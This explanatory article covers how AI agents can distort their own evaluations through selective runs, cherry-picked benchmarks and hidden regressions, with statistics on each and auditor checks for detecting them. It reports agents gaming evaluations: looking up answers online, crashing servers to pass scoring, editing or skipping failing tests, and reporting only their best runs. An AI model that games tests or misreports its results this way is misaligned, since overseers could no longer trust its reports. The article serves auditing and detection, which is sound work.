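# How AI systems can distort their own evaluations by choosing tests, choosing benchmarks and hiding regressions, and how auditors can detect it

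## What it means for an AI system to distort its own evaluation

An AI system distorts its own evaluation when its choice of which tests to run, which benchmarks to use or which results to report makes its work look better than it is. Every number in the report can be correct, but a reader who sees four good results and doesn't know that sixteen others exist will be misled. When human researchers do this, statisticians call it p-hacking or selective reporting.

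The problem has become practical because AI systems now run evaluations as well as undergo them. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that act through tools. They write code, run it, read the output and choose the next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent when the system, and not a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of research. Leading AI companies have started to use agents to speed up their own research and development, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that a survey from early 2026 found that 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

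### Benchmarks, test sets, seeds and regression tests

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, for example customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "fault". Developers train it on messages whose correct class they already know, then measure how good it is on messages that played no part in the training. They usually keep two sets of these, a validation set for choosing between versions of the program and a test set for one final measurement. A developer who compares fifty versions on the same messages and keeps the best has partly picked the version that happens to suit the quirks of those messages, so its score on them tends to be higher than it would be on new messages. Developers are therefore supposed to use the test set only once, a rule that *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) restates for automated research systems.

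A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. The metric is the formula that turns the results into a number, and two reasonable metrics can give the same system very different scores. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a fraud detector that never flags a payment is 99% accurate but catches none of the fraud.

A run is one execution of an experiment or test suite. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the program sees its examples. Runs with different seeds get slightly different scores by chance. For this reason, *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build models from tables of data, uses the median score of an agent's five runs rather than the best one.

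Software developers also worry about regressions, which are failures in something that used to work. To catch them, they keep regression tests, small programs that check earlier behaviour after every change. When a test fails, either the change did damage or the test is out of date. An agent can therefore justify removing a test it has just failed by saying that the test is out of date.

### An invented case

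Suppose a company asks an agent to improve its message classifier. The agent may edit the training code, start training runs and set up its own evaluation. It has 200 regression tests and 20 benchmarks that cover different years, languages and product lines. The next morning it reports, "better on all four benchmarks, tests pass". An auditor, meaning a person or program that checks whether a reported evaluation is credible, then has to decide how much to trust the report.

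Before it had any score, the agent had to decide what "improve" meant, such as better overall accuracy, greater speed, or better performance on rare kinds of message. It then had to choose which benchmarks to use, and whether to use all or only some of the examples in each. Twenty benchmarks allow 4,845 different sets of four. Luo and colleagues ran two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that both occasionally evaluated on a subset of the supplied data or on artificial data they had generated, and that the finished papers did not always disclose this. In one such run, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping, which sounds harmless.

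It also chose how often to measure. An agent that trains one version under ten seeds has ten scores to pick from, and if it computes three metrics each time, it has thirty. The agent can also choose when to stop. If it keeps trying after a bad result and quits after a good one, it will always finish on a good one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this at a company that tests product changes on live users. Staff asked the agent whether any seven-day period gave a statistically significant result, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. Each such analysis adds another chance of a false positive, and an agent can run them without the limit that an analyst's working hours once imposed.

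The last stage at which an evaluation can be distorted is the report, which can leave out failures. A run that crashes or times out has no score, so it can drop out of an average without anyone deciding to hide it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which describes a system for directing coding agents in research, includes one evaluation protocol that avoids this by counting timeouts, diverging training and failed datasets as declared failures.

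Each of these choices multiplies the number of ways to run an evaluation. Vaccaro (2026) makes this point in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* about experiments that use AI models as subjects. The researcher picks the model, the prompt wording, the retry policy, the exclusion rules and the metric, which can easily be combined in thousands of ways. Each combination takes seconds and pennies to try, and a published paper usually reports only one.

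### Three distortions

Selective testing means choosing which tests to run or report according to how they came out. In the invented case, the agent might train twelve versions that differ only in their seed and report only the luckiest. Something close to this happened in InnovationEval, which is described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. InnovationEval asks agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have not seen. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. *Beyond fabrication* treats this as selective reporting rather than invented reporting.

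An AI system distorts the measure of its performance when it chooses benchmarks after seeing the results. Suppose an agent scores its classifier on 20 benchmarks, finds that it improved on nine and got worse on eleven, and reports four of the nine as "the benchmarks". The claim "better on all four benchmarks" then suggests that the classifier improved across the board, when it got worse on most of the benchmarks tested. Switching to another metric after seeing the scores distorts the evaluation in the same way.

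Choosing tests or benchmarks exaggerates an AI system's gains, while hiding regressions conceals its losses. The agent can leave a failing test out of the final run, mark it as skipped, loosen its tolerance, delete it as obsolete, or report an average in which improvement elsewhere offsets the decline. If the agent removes failing tests and reports that "tests pass", the claim is true only of the tests that remain. An auditor therefore has to look for missing results instead of checking whether a number is too high.

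### Tampering, leaked answers and NIST's definition of cheating

Choosing tests, choosing benchmarks and hiding regressions differ from two better-known ways of getting an undeserved score. The first is evaluator tampering, in which the agent changes the code or data used to compute the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures this directly. The second is using leaked answers, in which the agent finds the solution and copies it.

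Both fall under what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls evaluation cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), an article from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines this as a model exploiting a gap between what an evaluator intends a task to measure and how the task actually works, so that its solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". The article's two categories are solution contamination, in which the model reaches information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to score highly without doing the intended task.

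CAISI found both when it searched its old evaluation logs with an AI review tool. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that each conceal a secret string, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 looked up published walkthroughs online. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability, but some models instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scoring system accepted this. Successful cheating made up at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. On the other benchmarks, the lower bound for each kind of successful cheating CAISI found was 0.3% or less, though unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The models date from 2025 and earlier.

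An agent that runs 20 benchmarks and reports four fits neither of NIST's categories, because no answer leaked and the grader worked correctly every time. Those categories rest on the assumption that an evaluator builds the task and a model attempts it. In this invented case, the agent does part of the evaluator's job, and the distortion occurs after scoring, when the agent selects which results to report. The harm is still the kind NIST describes, since the score no longer measures what the reader believes it measures. But an auditor who inspects the scoring code and repeats the four reported runs with the same seeds will confirm every figure.

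Editing regression tests to hide failures is both suppression and tampering, because it removes a sign of failure and alters the scoring code. CAISI saw models do this on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software. The models edited test files to change the expected outputs or skip failing tests. These edits didn't improve their scores, because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading, but a company may not have that safeguard for its own code.

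### Why no intent is needed

NIST's *Background* to these findings defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any explicit rule, whether or not it understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. NIST's reasons are practical. Exploiting a loophole spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood, and it penalises models that keep to the spirit of the task.

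For selection there is also a mathematical reason. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that studies whether a minimum wage affects employment and can look at teenagers or at adults. Its test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. For a group fixed in advance, a valid test guarantees that

Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α

whenever there is no effect, so that with α at 0.05 a false alarm comes up at most one time in twenty. The reader of the report, however, sees only the analysis that the agent selected, and needs a different guarantee:

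Pr(p ≤ α | the agent selected this analysis) ≤ α

If the agent looks at both groups and reports the one with the larger effect, the second statement can fail even though the first still holds for each group, the code is right and the description is accurate. Revising the analysis after looking at the data is enough to cause this error, and the error can be large. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for a compelling finding on simulated data with no effects, the agents reported a significant one more than half the time.

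*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tracks such a drift step by step. The researchers gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent also received a short statement of belief on one side or the other. The researchers asked for rigorous analysis and never for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round the two groups obtained nearly identical results. The gap widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when it picked the model to report. The same happened with three other questions. Of the 160 final reports, 86% passed an independent AI review for major methodological errors, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. Because the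 beliefs were planted, the study gives little evidence about which way unprimed agents lean. It does show that a final report can look sound despite heavy selection, and that agents can select results this way without being asked to.

Sometimes the selection happens outside the language model. In both systems that Luo and colleagues examined, an internal scoring mechanism selected which experiments went into the system's paper. It had access to the test-set results and favoured experiments that did well on them, even when their training or validation results were weak.

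AI systems that are free to choose what they test and report do not always distort the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects carried out by agents. The investigators read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to support a stronger conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results.

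### When selection is legitimate

Developing a model always involves selection. Tuning on a validation set is an open way of selecting by results, and it does no harm as long as the final score comes from data that wasn't used for tuning. Bespoke Labs, which tests agents in 24-hour sessions, lets them submit as often as they like and returns a validation score each time, but never shows them their scores on a hidden test. If an agent has only adapted to the validation data, the hidden test scores will show it.

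Running only some of the regression tests can be equally proper. A full suite may take hours, so developers commonly run the tests that exercise the code they have just changed. They choose tests based on the change, not on the results. An agent that runs 30 of 200 tests chosen this way and says so has reported honestly, though its report gives no assurance about the other 170.

Selection becomes distortion when the choice depends on the results and the reader is not told. If a report says that a score is the best of twelve runs, the score is still inflated by luck, but the reader can discount it. Vaccaro takes the same view of a researcher who tries fifteen wordings of a prompt before settling on one. This is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but the reader needs to know about it because the researcher may have chosen the fifteenth wording for producing the expected pattern.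 If the agent drew its four benchmarks by lot before training anything, the scores carry no selection bias, even if the report doesn't mention the draw. But a reader who sees only "better on all four benchmarks, tests pass" can't tell whether the agent chose the benchmarks that way or after seeing the results.

So the auditor has to reconstruct the choices behind the sentence, which comes down to questions like these:

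- How many versions did the agent train, under how many seeds, and which of them produced the reported scores?
- Which of the 20 benchmarks did it run at any point, and had it seen any scores when it settled on the four?
- Did it use each benchmark whole, and did the metric or the exclusion rules change along the way?
- Did the data behind the final scores also help to choose between versions?
- Better than what? Did the old classifier get the same data and the same amount of tuning, and is the gain larger than the difference between two seeds?
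- What became of the runs that crashed, timed out or came out worse, and why did the agent stop when it did?
- How many of the 200 regression tests ran on the final version, and what decided which ones?
- Did the agent edit, skip, delete or write any of the tests that "pass"?
- Does a run log, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote, executed and read back, exist for all of this, and could the agent have altered it?

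## How much selection alone can raise a score

An auditor who reads "better on all four benchmarks" needs to know roughly how large an improvement chance alone could produce. Suppose the agent's new classifier in the invented case is exactly as good as the old one. Its scores will still vary by chance, and the agent can report the high ones. How much this raises the reported scores depends mainly on how many results the agent can choose from and how large the test sets are.

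### At least one significant result

When there is no effect, a test at significance level α raises a false alarm with probability α and otherwise stays silent. N independent tests all stay silent with probability (1 − α)^N, so

Pr(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^N

With α = 0.05 and N = 20, the probability that no test comes out significant is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one "significant" improvement is 64%. Five tests give a 23% chance, and 14 are enough to make a false alarm more likely than not. A stricter level of α = 0.005 lowers the chance for 20 tests to about 10%, but an agent that runs 139 tests is again more likely than not to get a false alarm.

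### The best of twenty runs

The size of the error matters as much as its probability. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 80%, meaning that it would get 80% right on an endless supply of messages. On a test of n = 1,000 messages its score varies around 80% with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.26 percentage points. Now the agent makes 20 runs, scores each on its own fresh 1,000 messages, and reports the highest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.87 by 1.26 gives 2.4 points, so a classifier with 80% accuracy gets reported at about 82.4%.

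| Runs to choose from | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain on 200 items | Gain on 1,000 items | Gain on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 points | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of runs. Even 1,000 runs would add only about 4 points on the 1,000-message test. Using a smaller test increases the gain much more, and an agent allowed to choose its own benchmarks can choose small ones.

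These figures are too high for most real cases, because runs of one classifier usually share a test set and tend to fail on the same messages. If the test happens to contain many ambiguous messages, all 20 scores drop together. The agent can benefit only from luck that differs between runs. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

An auditor who has the individual answers from two runs can estimate ρ, the correlation between their errors. If both runs are 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, exactly one run is expected to be right on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the messages. If this happens on only 8%, ρ is 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. The factor √(1 − ρ) is then √0.25, or one half, so the best of 20 gains 1.2 points instead of 2.4.

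Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out the same effect for leaderboards, the public rankings of AI models. They ask how far ahead of a fixed competitor a model must be if its developer privately scored k variants and submitted the best. For 27 variants, the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are. They chose that number because Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it launched Llama 4. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a family of models with a lower average score could overtake a better family that had submitted only once.

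The correlation is hard to determine because it depends on how the score is calculated and what is treated as the random sample. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 exam questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). With all the questions pooled, the variants had a median correlation of about 0.90. But the score of interest was the plain average of the two accuracies, and GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, accounted for about 91% of the random variation in that average. For this score the correlation was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. In the 20-run example, the gain from selection would be 1.7 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.7 points at 0.92. The auditor therefore needs the correlation for the exact score the agent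 reported, and has to decide what counts as a fresh sample.

Many published leads are too small to have statistical support, even before allowing for selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model outranks the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 failed this test.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in real tuning in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven open models, then scored the candidates on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reporting the best-scoring prompt gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, on average. Part of that gap is probably a real difference in quality rather than luck, because the reference blends all the shortlisted prompts in nearly equal shares. For a better estimate of the luck, they also picked the winner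 on half the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten such splits. This lowered the figure by 0.7 to 0.9 points for every combination of subject and search method.

### Four benchmarks out of twenty

The agent in the invented case reports four results instead of one, which looks more convincing. If the new classifier is no better than the old one and the benchmarks are independent, dividing the improvement on each benchmark by its standard deviation gives 20 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

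1. Sorted from the top, the four highest of 20 such draws lie on average at 1.87, 1.41, 1.13 and 0.92.
2. Their sum is 5.33, so they average 1.33 standard deviations above zero.
3. A reader who takes the four for an unselected sample will reason that an average of four independent draws has a standard deviation of 1/√4 = 0.5.
4. The reported average is then 1.33/0.5 = 2.66 standard deviations above zero. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, gives this a p-value of about 0.004.

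The reader sees a result that should come up by chance once in 250 attempts, but an agent with no real improvement gets it on an average night by choosing which benchmarks to report. An agent that chooses after seeing the results can even more easily claim "better on all four benchmarks" without giving the size of the gain. With no real effect, each benchmark is as likely to go up as down, and the chance that at least four of 20 go up is 99.9%.

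### Why asking for more datasets can make it worse

A natural response is to demand results on more datasets. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, show that this can help the cherry-picker. In their model a reporter knows the improvement on each of N_A available datasets and publishes N_P of them. The improvements are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ, the true improvement, and standard deviation 1. If the published ones average m, the standard p-value is

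p = Pr(Z ≥ m√N_P)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The published average therefore counts as significant at the 0.05 level once it exceeds 1.645/√N_P. This bar sinks towards zero as the reporter publishes more datasets, because a large honest sample would average out the luck. The average of a hand-picked fifth does not sink. With 4 datasets out of 20, the bar is 0.82 and the expected average is 1.33. With 20 out of 100, the bar is 0.37 and the expected average is 1.39, which corresponds to a p-value of less than one in a billion.

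Komiyama and Maehara's Theorem 1 covers a single published dataset and gives the formula for N tests above. Theorem 2 is the general version. It takes a true improvement of zero and a margin ε between 0 and 1/2, and requires that

N_P/N_A ≤ 1/2 − ε and N_P ≥ max( ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), 8 ln(1/α)/ε² )

Under these conditions the reporter can reach p ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem as posted has "at least δ", which must be a mistake, because the proof in the appendix gives 1 − δ. Under the posted wording, a smaller δ would also mean using more datasets for a lower guaranteed probability of success.

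The theorem's conditions are stricter than a cherry-picker needs. With a quarter of the datasets published and α and δ both at 0.05, the theorem requires at least 384 published datasets, yet the agent that publishes 4 out of 20 already gets a significant result more than nine times in ten. A cherry-picker can also publish more than half of the datasets. The theorem's one-half limit appears because the proof requires even the weakest published dataset to exceed the significance threshold on its own, while the test uses only the average. For example, if a reporter has 50 datasets and drops the worst ten, or one in five, those ten average about −1.37, so the other 40 average about +0.34, which is above the threshold of 0.26 for 40 datasets.

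If the auditor knows how many datasets the reporter had, there is a direct correction. Komiyama and Maehara's conservative p-value assumes the worst, namely that the reporter picked the top N_P out of N_A, and asks how often a reporter with no real improvement would do at least as well:

p_con(m) = Pr(average of the top N_P of N_A standard normal draws ≥ m)

(Their formula prints the inequality the other way round, but they describe the quantity as a survival function, which needs the direction used here.) There seems to be no closed formula, so they estimate it by simulation. They draw 20 random numbers, average the top four, repeat this many times, and count how often the average reaches the reported one. It reaches the reported 1.33 nearly half the time, so the result that looked like a one in 250 chance is ordinary when choosing the top four of 20.

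The conservative test has less statistical power, which is the chance of recognising a real improvement. To reach a p-value of 0.05 with four benchmarks out of 20, the observed improvements must average about 1.9 standard deviations under the conservative test, compared with 0.82 under the standard test. An honest agent that picked its four benchmarks at random, and whose classifier truly improves by 1.24 standard deviations on each, would pass the standard test 80% of the time and the conservative one about 10% of the time. Komiyama and Maehara show more generally, in their Theorem 3, that the conservative test will mostly miss true improvements smaller than roughly Φ̄⁻¹(N_P/N_A), the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability N_P/N_A. For 4 out of 20, that value is about 0.84. They prefer to have an inspector retest the claim on freshly drawn datasets, which keeps more power.

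The honest agent can solve this more easily by reporting all 20 benchmarks. The auditor then has no selection to correct for, and the standard test on 20 results has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of only 0.56 standard deviations. An agent that withholds 16 results loses most of its evidence and the auditor's trust. The conservative p-value also depends on N_A, which the auditor of a finished report usually doesn't know.

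### Learning a test set from its scores

All of this assumes that the candidates existed before the agent saw any scores. Yang and Chen say that their guarantee does not cover candidates that a developer generated in response to benchmark feedback, which is how agents work. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test set, and it can distort scores more than picking the best of a fixed list.

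On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers come from coin flips, nobody can truly do better than 50%. An agent can still get a higher score by submitting 101 lists of random answers and using the scores it gets back, which are all close to 50%. It first reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so that the lists are now right on about 51.3% of the questions, on average. It then takes the majority answer to each question across the 101 lists. The combined list scores about 60% on this test, though it would still get 50% on new questions. Keeping the best single list would have given only about 54%. With 1,001 lists, the majority vote reaches about 79%.

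The agent in this example never saw a correct answer. But each list that scores above 50% matches the answer key slightly more often than not, and the vote combines many of these slight agreements.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with a routine that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a label set by a coin flip, and split them evenly into training and test sets. Their simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the test data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier averaged above 63% accuracy on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst had already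 used the test set to choose the attributes, there was no gap between training and test scores, the usual warning sign of overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues also explain how to limit the damage. If everything the agent has learned from the test set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k different things it could do next. An analysis that would mislead with probability β if the agent had fixed it in advance therefore misleads with probability at most 2^k × β. For accuracy on n test items, this leads to a guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, the reported score differs from the true one by at most

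√( (ln(2/δ) + k ln 2) / (2n) )

With 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed margin is 4.3 points if the agent has learned nothing, 7.3 points after ten bits and 19 points after a hundred. An exact score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so seeing it once can reveal up to ten bits, while a reply of "better" or "not better" reveals one. The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues propose and the related Ladder mechanism both work by limiting how many bits the agent gets. The margin is a worst case, but the coin-flip example comes within a factor of two of it. The agent in that example used one bit per list, about a hundred in all, and its score ended ten points above its true value.

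### Why reused test sets have often held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of competitions, where teams can submit many models against one fixed set. If the worst case were typical, scores on the most popular benchmarks would mean very little by now.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had worked on intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the later models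 should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the overall drop to slightly harder images.

Part of the explanation is that the models' results are correlated, which also limits the gain from picking the best of 20 runs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it. Picking the best of a hundred similar models therefore raises the score less than picking the best of a hundred different ones.

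This evidence supports rankings more than it supports scores. An auditor who relied on the old ImageNet accuracies would have ranked the models correctly but had the wrong accuracy for each. The evidence also concerns large differences. Mania and colleagues put the progress since the 2012 model AlexNet at about 17 points in top-5 accuracy, which counts a model as right if any of its five best guesses is. A stable order across such a range is weak evidence that one agent's two-point gain is real. The models also came from people who published their methods and wanted them to work elsewhere. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes agent research loops as a new, high-capacity case of the same problem, because the hypotheses, the code and the data can all change in response to one validation signal.

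*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on MLE-bench, where agents enter past data-science competitions. Picking each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates how much the agents overfit the validation data, because picking by test score also selects the luckiest result on the test. From their own experiments with fixed data splits and hidden labels, Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the apparent overfitting came from noise in the evaluation, such as bugs that inflated scores and favourable random splits, and not from memorised data. That is encouraging for people who build agents, because they can reduce noise, but less so for auditors, because noise allows best-of-N selection to inflate a score.

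Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested adaptive reuse directly. Claude agents worked on eight machine-learning tasks for up to several hundred rounds each, and saw a validation score after every round but never the validation data. Their scores on a separate held-out set stayed close to the validation scores throughout. The agents did as well when the only feedback was whether a model beat the best so far. Bertran and colleagues think the scores stayed close because successful strategies can be described briefly. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent could match the original model to within 5% from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A description that short has hardly any room for quirks of the validation set.

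The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on validation examples. Agents' ordinary behaviour therefore seems fairly safe, but access to the examples and instructions to maximise the score can change that. The reassuring runs used a neutral prompt and validation sets of at least 5,000 items for all eight tasks. They are weak evidence about an agent that queries a 200-message benchmark thousands of times, where luck affects scores most and each score costs almost nothing.

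## Finding the runs that were left out of the report

The more runs an agent can choose from, the more selection can raise its score, but a report such as "better on all four benchmarks, tests pass" doesn't give the number of runs. Training a model leaves traces in several places, and the agent usually can't edit all of them. An auditor can use these traces to rebuild the list of runs and compare it with the report.

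### Rebuilding the list of runs

| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job records | The scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines | Every job that started, when it ended and whether it crashed | Scores, and separate runs inside one job |
| Saved models | Files that the training code writes to disk | Versions that trained for long enough to be worth saving, often with their settings and seed | Versions that crashed early or that the agent deleted |
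| Compute bill | The cloud provider | Total machine time | Which runs used the time, and anything that takes only seconds |
| Run log | The software that runs the agent | Commands, outputs and scores, in order | Work by helper agents that have logs of their own |

In the invented case, the report describes a single new classifier. The scheduler lists 14 overnight training jobs, of which eleven finished, two crashed, and one was cancelled by the agent. A finished run takes about two GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one training chip used for one hour), so the eleven should have used about 22. The three incomplete jobs used another three, which makes 25, but the bill is for 31. The extra six GPU-hours are enough for three more runs, and the run log shows that the agent started three on a machine it had already reserved, without going through the scheduler. The full list therefore has 17 runs, 14 of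 them complete.

Next the auditor compares the settings of the complete runs. If twelve of them differ only in their seed, they are twelve measurements of one method. Suppose they average 80.1% and the report gives the highest score, 81.9%. If the report claims that the new training method works better, the fair figure is 80.1%. If it claims only that this saved model is good, 81.9% is the model's real score on that test, but the model will probably do worse on new messages because the agent picked it for that score.

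The auditor should check that every run on the list either appears in the report or was left out for a good reason, and that every result in the report came from a run on the list.

If the agent wrote a plan before it started, the auditor can also compare the plan with the report. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave survey data to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had earlier used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times, writing a plan each time before fitting its statistical models. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models on average, but it delivered 53. Codex planned 19 and delivered 18 on average, though single attempts ranged from 2 to 58. The human teams fitted about 1.8 times as many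 models as they had planned, mostly through undocumented robustness checks. A mismatch with the plan is therefore common and proves little by itself, but the auditor can use it to identify which models to ask about. A compute bill would not have helped here, because these models take very little machine time to fit.

Many auditors will not get all of these records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, citing the survey by Ding and colleagues, note that released AI research systems rarely expose the seeds, traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result. An auditor who can get only one record from outside the agent's control should ask for the job records or the bill. Either can show that the report is incomplete, although neither contains scores.

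A report can save the auditor most of this work by stating how many runs were done. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven AI models as research agents, with three runs of each model on each of 36 tasks, or 756 runs in all. It reports both the average and the best score from each set of three. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who saw only the best scores would therefore overrate every model, especially those whose scores vary most.

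### Gaps that change the result

Many missing runs are harmless. Some were short checks that the code worked, and others ended because a machine broke down. In one of the two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, until the agent fixed the fault. Leaving out such a run doesn't bias the report, because the crash was unrelated to the method's quality. A missing run matters when it bears on the claim and the agent already knew its result when deciding what to report.

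Unreported seeds are the simplest gap of this kind. The auditor should count the seeds for both the old classifier and the new one. If the agent trained the old classifier once and the new one twelve times, and compared the old score with the best new one, the new classifier would score about 1.6 standard deviations higher on average even if it were no better.

A score from part of a test set can be harder to spot, because a report may name the benchmark without giving the number of examples. The auditor can count the predictions in the output file and compare the total with the size of the benchmark. Sometimes the score alone can reveal a mismatch. Accuracy on a test of 1,000 messages must be a multiple of 0.1%, so a score of 83.33% must come from a different number of messages, such as 300. Psychologists have a similar check called the GRIM test, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe as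 flagging averages that are impossible for the stated sample size.

An agent can also stop as soon as it gets a good result. Suppose again that a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 1.26 points, and that the agent stops at the first run to reach 81%. About 21% of runs will reach it by luck, so the agent needs fewer than five runs on average. In the run list, the last run will also be the best, and the work will end right after it with time and money left over. Unused money alone is weak evidence, because agents can also stop early without a good result. Both agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model calls, even though their own AI reviewer was still recommending rejection.

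Retrying has a similar effect on pass-or-fail tests. A test that passes by chance 30% of the time will pass at least once in five tries with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A retry is legitimate if the machine failed, but a retry after the software fails the test is another sample, and an honest report includes the failures, as in "passed one time in five". Training that diverges, meaning that the model's errors grow instead of shrinking, is also a result, because it shows that the method is unstable.

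The company that built an agent can leave out runs too. Some developers test research agents by submitting the agents' papers to scientific conferences, for review by people who don't know who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. The developers of The AI Scientist v2 sent three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A reader learns much more about the system from knowing that one in three succeeded than from knowing only that a workshop accepted a paper.

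### How two AI scientist systems chose their results in 2025

The most detailed experiment on this kind of selection is by Luo and colleagues, who tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. On a public benchmark, a system might do well because its language model had seen the answers in training, so the researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a sequence of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the sequence. The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as:

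- the sequence contains exactly three triangles
- the fourth symbol is red
- the number of squares is even
- the first triangle comes before the first diamond

The system has to train a classifier that predicts whether the rule accepts a sequence. The researchers made the rule and the data, so they could control every score the system might see.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both choose among candidate experiments with an internal scoring step that has access to the test results. Agent Laboratory gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 evaluates the whole set together and picks one.

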